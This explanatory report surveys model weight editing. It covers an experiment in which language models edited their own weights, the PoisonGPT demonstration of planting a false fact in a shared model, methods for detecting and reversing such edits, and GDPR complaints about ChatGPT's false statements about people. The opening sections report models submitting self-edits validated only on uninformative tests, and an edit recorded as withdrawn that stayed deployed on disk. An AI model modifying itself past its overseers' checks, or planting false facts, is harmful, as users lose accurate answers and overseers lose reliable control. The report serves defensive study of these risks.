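In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published on 19 November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues had each model edit its own weights instead of using a stronger model as the editor. They call this self-rewriting, and they blocked gradients and optimisers throughout. They gave four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, access to their own weights, a record of their answers to practice problems, and up to 20 runs of the model. All four had many answers cut off by the token limit.

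The smallest model made no edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights, found that every edit it tested broke it, and withdrew its changes only when it had one run left. The 9B model also added noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit anyway, and its accuracy on 200 new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

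Only the 27B model improved itself. In its best session, it raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers. The model's explanation was that this makes the layers forget sooner. Fewer answers hit the token limit, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model answered each problem eight times, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

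That session was one of eight that included an outside check. Before the model submitted an edit, separate software compared the edited and unedited versions on 256 practice problems that the model could not read or use. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw. It withdrew in five sessions. In three of these it had already rejected every edit it tried, and in the other two it dropped an edit after the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table lists the three edits it submitted.

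| Session | Gain in the outside check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The check could expose useless edits and would surely have exposed the 9B model's severe failure. But it gave the same result for the best edit and for the first session's edit, whose gain on new problems could be due to chance. Noise is part of the reason, since each check had a standard error of 1.2 or 1.5 points. The check also capped answers at 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

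Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and the check compared each new edit with the original model rather than with the best edit so far. If session 8 had come first and session 1 last, the final model would have been six points less accurate than the one session 8 produced. Three edits of different quality would arrive in rising order one time in six by chance.

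The 27B model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it applied the same rule to 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy reached 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy was 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes had lowered accuracy by 22 points.

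### Testing an edit before release

The 9B model chose its own test problems, and they did not reveal the damage. An operator should therefore keep a set of test questions that the editor never sees. For a factual edit, the set needs a broad sample of questions the model answered correctly before the edit, as well as the usual questions about the fact and its neighbours. The broad sample matters most for catching a collapse, because questions the model already got wrong can't show that it has lost knowledge.

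The comparison should include both the original weights and the version already in use. It should also include a simpler remedy, because Qwen's default setting did about as well as Astra's edit. The tests should match the conditions users will have, such as the token limit and system prompt. If an edit has several parts, the operator can test them separately and discard those that contribute nothing, as Fan and colleagues required in the later sessions.

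In these experiments, the editor made the final decision even after the outside check. A deployed system needs a rule that the editor can't override, such as one that blocks any edit that lowers accuracy on the reserved questions by more than a set amount. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as task performance, and that a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

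One session in the researchers' records gives a reason to check the saved file as well as the model's decision. In its first session, before the outside check existed, the 27B model concluded that its edit didn't help on new problems and wrote code to withdraw it. The software didn't run code from the model's final message, so the rejected edit, which covered ten matrices, stayed on disk. The researchers counted the edit as withdrawn, but an automated release system that loaded the saved weights would have deployed it.

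## A false fact hidden in a shared model: PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security put an edited copy of GPT-J on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the copy named Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they made the change with ROME, the formula for writing one fact into one matrix. They uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that built GPT-J.

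The company wanted to show that a school, for example, could give such a model to students without noticing the problem. As evidence, it reported that the edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic statements. This is weak evidence about this edit, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space history.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced that the model was malicious. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the model had been downloaded over 40 times by then. The model's page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. If so, the demonstration didn't test whether the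 model would fool an unsuspecting user.

Mithril's article also promoted a product, inviting readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a tool meant to give cryptographic proof of which data and code produced a model. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, called Mithril's framing an advertisement, but she agreed that provenance was a key issue and that existing ways of examining models could miss important behaviour. Huynh conceded that Mithril hadn't told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand and that more coordination would have helped.

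### Why a benchmark misses one altered fact

Suppose there are N questions someone could ask a model, and an edit changes the answers to m of them. If a benchmark picks n questions at random, the chance that it includes at least one changed answer is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n$$

Suppose N is two million, roughly the number of Wikidata facts in UltraEdit's largest test. An edit with perfect locality changes one answer, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a 0.05% chance of including it. A 50% chance would require at least a million questions. Good locality, which honest operators want, therefore also makes a dishonest edit harder to detect. A crude edit that changed 1% of all answers would be much easier to find, since 300 questions would include a changed answer 95% of the time.

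Even if the benchmark includes the altered fact, one more wrong answer lowers a 1,000-question score by only 0.1 percentage points. To notice the edit, someone would have to compare the edited model's answers with the original's one by one. That requires the original model, and anyone who has it can more easily compare the files.

A model can also pass general benchmarks after edits with poor locality. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to plant misinformation in Llama 3 and measured locality of only 41.7% on their own test. Yet five such edits lowered the model's scores on four general tests by at most 1.3 points, presumably because those tests rarely cover anything close to the edited facts.

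### How serious the risk is

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have largely overlooked the danger of malicious editing. Editing software is free, cheap to run and precise, and model-sharing sites don't verify what an uploader claims to have changed. Few users or regulators are looking for such edits, and people tend to assume a false answer is an ordinary error. They also review 2024 experiments in which edits did more than insert one false fact. In one experiment, adding a single biased sentence to Llama 3 increased its bias in most other categories. In others, edits weakened a model's safety training, or an edited model passed false claims on to unedited ones in conversation.

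They also answer three objections. The first is that editing ruins models. They consider this damage fixable, and the damage described in earlier sections mostly comes from hundreds or thousands of edits, while a forger may need only one. The second is that most people use commercial models, whose owners control the weights. They reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could tamper with a commercial model, much as someone changed Grok's prompt without approval. The third is that unedited models already contain errors and bias. They answer that existing checks are designed to detect systematic patterns, which a targeted edit may not produce.

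Weight edits carry over poorly to questions that depend on the edited fact, which limits the harm. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to plant facts in Llama 3, the model recalled every one, but on multi-step questions it gave the answer that followed from those facts only 21.0% of the time, up from 15.6% before editing.

As of September 2025, there was no confirmed case of an attacker releasing a poisoned model to the public, according to Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025). Attackers do impersonate other organizations on Hugging Face, however. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a repository that posed as an official OpenAI release but spread password-stealing software rather than an edited fact. It recorded about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated that number.

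### Checking a model against a trusted copy

The most reliable defence is to compare the downloaded file's hash with the original's. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and in practice it changes whenever any byte does. A user with only the original's published hash could have exposed PoisonGPT in minutes. But a different hash doesn't show what changed or why, and an openly fine-tuned model will never match the original.

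With both sets of weights, an investigator can often find out which fact changed. ROME's update has the form Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where k\* is the key for the edited subject and C describes ordinary keys. Multiplying by C leaves Λk\*ᵀ, a matrix in which every row points along the key. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, this gives

$$(W'-W)\,C = \begin{bmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.6&1.6\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

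and the top row points along (1, 1), the key of the edited fact. The investigator then runs the original model on a list of possible subjects and looks for one whose key points the same way.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extended this to MEMIT and AlphaEdit and recovered over 99% of edited subjects in Llama 3 8B. The method works only if the true subject is on the list of candidates and the investigator knows which editing method was used. They present it as a privacy attack, because it can also reveal whose personal details a company tried to remove. They also show that an editor can obscure these traces, so finding none doesn't prove that a model is unedited.

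### Signatures and provenance records

A user who doesn't have the original can rely on a signature instead. The publisher lists the model's file hashes and signs the list with a private key. The user's software then checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common format for this, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

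A signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that their contents are true. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. Checking the signature helps only if the user's software requires a particular signer, here EleutherAI. Provenance records also document the data and code behind a model, which is what Mithril promised with AICert. But if a falsehood was already in the training data, even a perfect record would only show where it came from.

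By late 2026, model hosts had only partly adopted signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF reports that it also integrated the format into Google's Kaggle, but calls that version a prototype. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says its signing library was designed for hosts such as Hugging Face to build in, but none of the sources cited here reports that Hugging Face has done so. Users don't always check signatures either. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still had to verify models manually when they downloaded them to run.

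Many people also run a compressed copy made by someone other than the developer, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. To link the copy to the signed original, a third party would have to repeat the compression and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough information to repeat the compression exactly. Missing records were the main obstacle. When Liu and Tsai supplied two undisclosed settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Where an exact rebuild isn't possible, their statistical checks can detect randomly scattered tampering once it affects more than about 0.2% of the weights, but can miss a targeted change.

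### When there is no trusted original

Without an original model to compare against, a hash or a signature from an unknown publisher can't show whether a model was edited, so the user has to look for traces of an edit in the model itself. Methods for finding these traces work best on ROME edits to older models and much less well on AlphaEdit edits.

One approach tests individual answers. ROME tends to make a model unusually confident in the new answer, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a small classifier to recognise this from the model's internal vectors and output probabilities. It needed only 126 training examples. For zsRE facts in GPT-J, its F1 score was 98% for ROME, 89% for MEMIT and 76% for MALMEN, a method related to MEND. For CounterFact facts, the scores were 91%, 78% and 62%. A classifier trained on edits to GPT-J also worked on a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to follow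 instructions, so an investigator can train the classifier on a related model.

However, the user must already have a list of facts to check. On an evenly split test set, the precision and recall behind the 98% score mean that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. Checking 10,000 facts to find one planted falsehood would therefore produce about 140 false alarms. The classifier also assumes a known editing method, and Mao and colleagues found that such detectors don't carry over well to methods they weren't trained on.

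In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examine the weights directly, so they need no list of facts. To identify the planted answer, they make hundreds of practice edits and train one layer of the model to output each edit's new answer when given only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input.

To reverse an edit, they use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size:

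$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, and often a large one, so much of it ends up in the first few pieces. Removing those pieces removes most of the edit and requires no training or knowledge of the fact. The table gives their results, in percent, for single ROME edits to CounterFact facts.

| Model | Planted answer named | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
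|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

These figures make both methods look better than they would be in practice. The practice edits started from clean weights, which a user without the original model wouldn't have. The reversal results come from removing the number of pieces that worked best for each model, between 11 and 15, and finding that number required comparing the answers with the original model's. Removing a single piece restored 87% of answers in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama 3.

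Tracing identified the planted answer only 2–3% of the time when the edit was made with AlphaEdit. Reversal still restored 64% of answers in Llama 3, but it required removing 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix. AlphaEdit writes in unused directions, which probably keeps its edits out of the largest pieces.

The same decomposition can help show whether anyone has edited a model at all. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 and 1.84. The test requires neither the original model nor a list of facts, but these averages don't establish how often it would flag an unedited model as edited.

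Reversing everything is a poor remedy if a model also contains useful corrections. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrink only the parts of the large pieces that matter to chosen facts. They made 100 edits and reversed 50. In the best cases, such as ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, about 96% of the reversed facts matched the original model's output, and 74% of the other edits still gave the same output as before the reversal. For AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 on the zsRE dataset, those figures fell to 41% and 49%. The user has to know which facts to reverse, so a detector has to find them first.

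Edits can be reversed because the old fact often survives in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off some of the weights changed by ROME and MEMIT. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of other edits, which suggests that both methods suppress the old answer without erasing it. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes another way to recover pre-edit answers, using the edited weights and internal vectors but not the original model or the name of the editing method. The paper presents this mainly as a privacy risk, because the method could recover personal information that a developer believed it had deleted, but a regulator could also use it to check whether a deletion had worked.

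## Correcting false statements about real people: the complaints against ChatGPT

European law already gives people a right to the kind of correction that knowledge editing is meant to make. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Norway also applies, covers information about identifiable people. Its accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), requires a company to keep this information accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people demand that the company correct false information about them. Article 15 lets them ask what information the company holds about them and where it came from.

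These rules suit a customer database, where a clerk can open a record and change a date, but a language model has no such record. The Vienna privacy group noyb has nonetheless filed two complaints asking regulators to apply the rules to ChatGPT.

### A wrong birth date

On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the group's co-founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it.

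According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't make the correction. It could filter or block prompts containing Schrems's name, but this would also block all other information about him. Schrems had also asked for a copy of his data, and the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports that OpenAI sent only his account information.

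The request fits the notation for an edit almost perfectly:

(Max Schrems, date of birth, wrong date → right date).

Researchers had been using ROME to make changes like this for two years, so correction was possible in at least some language models. But they had tested it on open models, mostly small ones, so their results don't establish that it would have worked reliably in ChatGPT. Rectification would also make ChatGPT give the complainant's real birthday to anyone who asked. Someone who values privacy might prefer an edit that makes the model answer that it doesn't know.

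### A murder that never happened

The other complaint, which noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public profile. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) states that nobody has ever accused him of any crime.

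The answer contained true details, including his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder reports that it is unclear where ChatGPT got them or why it invented the murders. Some of these details could be right by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and the answer first listed two sons and only later a third.

When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him what the privacy group noyb calls a "template-answer". The group asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its answers about Holmen were accurate, and also suggested a fine. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes OpenAI as saying that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, "since been enhanced with online search capabilities". The group agrees that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once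 it began searching the web for people's names, but objects that the false data may still be in the model.

noyb's complaint asks for fine-tuning, but its *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that Holmen can't be certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Even retraining might not be enough. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* points out that such statements don't reproduce errors in the training data. If no document called Holmen a murderer, OpenAI has nothing to leave out of the next training run, and the new model could generate a different false story.

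### Two cases waiting in Ireland

Both complaints ended up with the Irish Data Protection Commission. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads the case, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024) names an Irish subsidiary as responsible for users' data in most of Europe. In the Norwegian complaint, noyb argued that the Irish office mainly handled sales and that OpenAI made the real decisions in the United States.

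The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in May 2024, then decided in September that the case wasn't Austria's alone to handle. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its log of the case, records that the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The Norwegian complaint had reached Ireland by the end of June 2025. Neither complaint had led to a decision by late 2026. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, showed the birth-date complaint as pending after two years and five months, and noyb listed the Norwegian one as pending after one year and eight months.

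Companies have had little guidance in the meantime. A task force of European regulators published a report on ChatGPT in May 2024, but it contained only "preliminary views", according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

OpenAI's written position barely changed over the same period. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI told users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output, and promised to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has the same wording.

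OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* sets out the procedure for such requests, which is meant to stop information from appearing in responses. It doesn't mention changing the model. The person has to supply proof of identity, links to the chats and reasons why the information is wrong. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse. It also warns that it can't investigate disputed facts. A private individual whom ChatGPT calls a murderer should have a strong case on these criteria, though it can be hard to document that a crime never happened.

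### The name ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". This was one way OpenAI was already suppressing answers about particular people. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same fault with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat.

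Users soon found three more names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists all six and suggests why some were banned. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Nobody found a complaint by Zittrain or by the sixth man, David Faber.

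OpenAI explained the error for only one name. According to ZME Science, it told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer. Within days ChatGPT could write that name again, but the other five still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI evidently had a tool for blocking names, and the history of Hood, Turley and Scorza suggests that it used the tool to handle complaints. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who had filed an earlier GDPR complaint, recalls that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking output about him.

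A filter of this kind is separate from the model. If f is the unchanged model and x the prompt, the product does roughly this:

$$\text{reply}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{error} & \text{if a listed name appears in } x \text{ or } f(x) \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both conditions are needed to explain what users saw. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also caused the error, although the prompt didn't contain the name, so the software must have been checking the model's output as well. An edit would replace f with a new model f′, but here f stayed the same. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) gives the clearest evidence, which is that the fault affected only the consumer apps. Developers using OpenAI's models through the API got the names as usual, so a false story about Hood could presumably still have appeared in their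 products.

The filter matched a string of letters and couldn't distinguish between people named David Mayer, so any David Mayer who pasted in his CV would have had the chat cut off. Many people guessed that the target was the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, but he denied having asked for anything, and ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". Techdirt suggested a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant who used the same name. After the repair, Entrepreneur found that when asked about the name, ChatGPT explained that it could refer to several people and asked for context, which is a much better way to handle namesakes.

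According to Entrepreneur, Ars Technica suggested that people could also use blocked names to interfere with the chatbot. They would presumably do this by putting one in a document they don't want it to process.

### Whether a model holds data about a person

The privacy group noyb argues that the GDPR's duty of accuracy covers information a company keeps internally as much as information it shares. On that view, blocking an answer only hides false data that OpenAI still has to correct. If the duty instead applies only to what ChatGPT tells people, a good enough filter might satisfy it.

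Others argue that the model holds no such data. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models don't keep copies of the text they learn from and only predict likely words. Techdirt also argues that a model isn't a database, and would put the liability on anyone who publishes its output without checking it. Jansen says that whether an invented statement about someone is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen looks factual because it includes dates, ages and a prison sentence.

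The research on editing gives some support to each side. A model can store a fact without storing a copy of any sentence, as ROME's edit to the Eiffel Tower's location showed. If ChatGPT gave Schrems the same wrong birthday every time, it would be reasonable to call that a stored error.

Holmen's case is less clear. OpenAI acknowledges that the same question can get different answers because the choice of words is partly random, and the complaint quotes only one conversation. If the story came up again in many new chats, the model would contain something that needed correcting, but if it never did, the only thing to erase would be the saved chat.

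Finding out takes more chats than one might expect. If a model repeats a false statement with probability p in each new chat, the chance that n chats all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of chats produce a false accusation, a test of 100 chats would find none 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 chats to reduce that chance to 5%. Even a 1% rate would mean a lot of false accusations in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

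### Four remedies compared

The table compares four ways of stopping a false statement about someone.

| Remedy | Does it work for other wordings? | Does it affect anything else? | Does it survive a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Often not | Other facts about the person, and possibly namesakes | No |
| Correction in the prompt | Usually, if the software supplies it and the model accepts it | Little, if supplied only when relevant | Yes, but needs retesting |
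| Web search | Yes, if the search runs and finds an accurate page | It can bring in errors from the web | Yes, if the new product also searches |
| Name filter | Yes, if the name appears | Everyone with that name | Yes |

**Weight edits.** A weight edit is the only one of the four that changes the model itself. In the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME corrected most of Llama 3's wrong answers when it made a single edit, but almost none after 1,000 edits in a row. Complaints about false statements also arrive one after another, although making the corrections in batches would help.

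An edit may also work in only one direction. If it stops the model from answering "murderer" when a user asks about Holmen, a user who asks which Norwegian father killed his sons might still get his name, because that question doesn't produce the key for "Holmen". Two people called David Mayer would have nearly the same key unless the rest of the prompt distinguished them, so an edit for one could change answers about the other.

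A weight edit may not amount to erasure either, because the old answer often remains in the model. When it does, noyb's objection to filters also applies to the edit. In an open model, anyone who compares the edited weights with the originals may be able to identify the person who complained. The edit is also lost when the company trains a new model from scratch.

A correction written into the prompt can be more precise than a weight edit, because it can specify which David Mayer it means. But a system prompt has no room for a sentence about every person who complains, and a line denying that Holmen killed his sons would put the accusation into every conversation. Retrieval could limit the correction to conversations that mention his name. To catch the question about Norwegian fathers, which doesn't name him, the software would also have to search with the model's draft answer, as MeLLo does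 at each step of a longer question.

Web search is the only remedy that both sides agree stopped the false answer about Holmen. But his case is unusually favourable, because a search for his name now presumably finds news reports explaining that the story was false. Most private individuals have no such coverage. ChatGPT also doesn't always search when it should, as its denial of Maduro's capture showed, and when it doesn't search, it answers from its weights.

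**Filters.** A filter on Holmen's name would work on the question about Norwegian fathers if the software checks the output. It would also carry over to new models. Hood's name still caused errors in December 2024, about a year and a half after a Techdirt reader first noticed the block, though OpenAI had released several models in between. The filter is crude because it removes true statements along with false ones. A narrower version could have another model read each draft that mentions Holmen and block only those that accuse him of a crime. This would still leave the weights unchanged, but ChatGPT could answer other questions about him and help other people who share his name.
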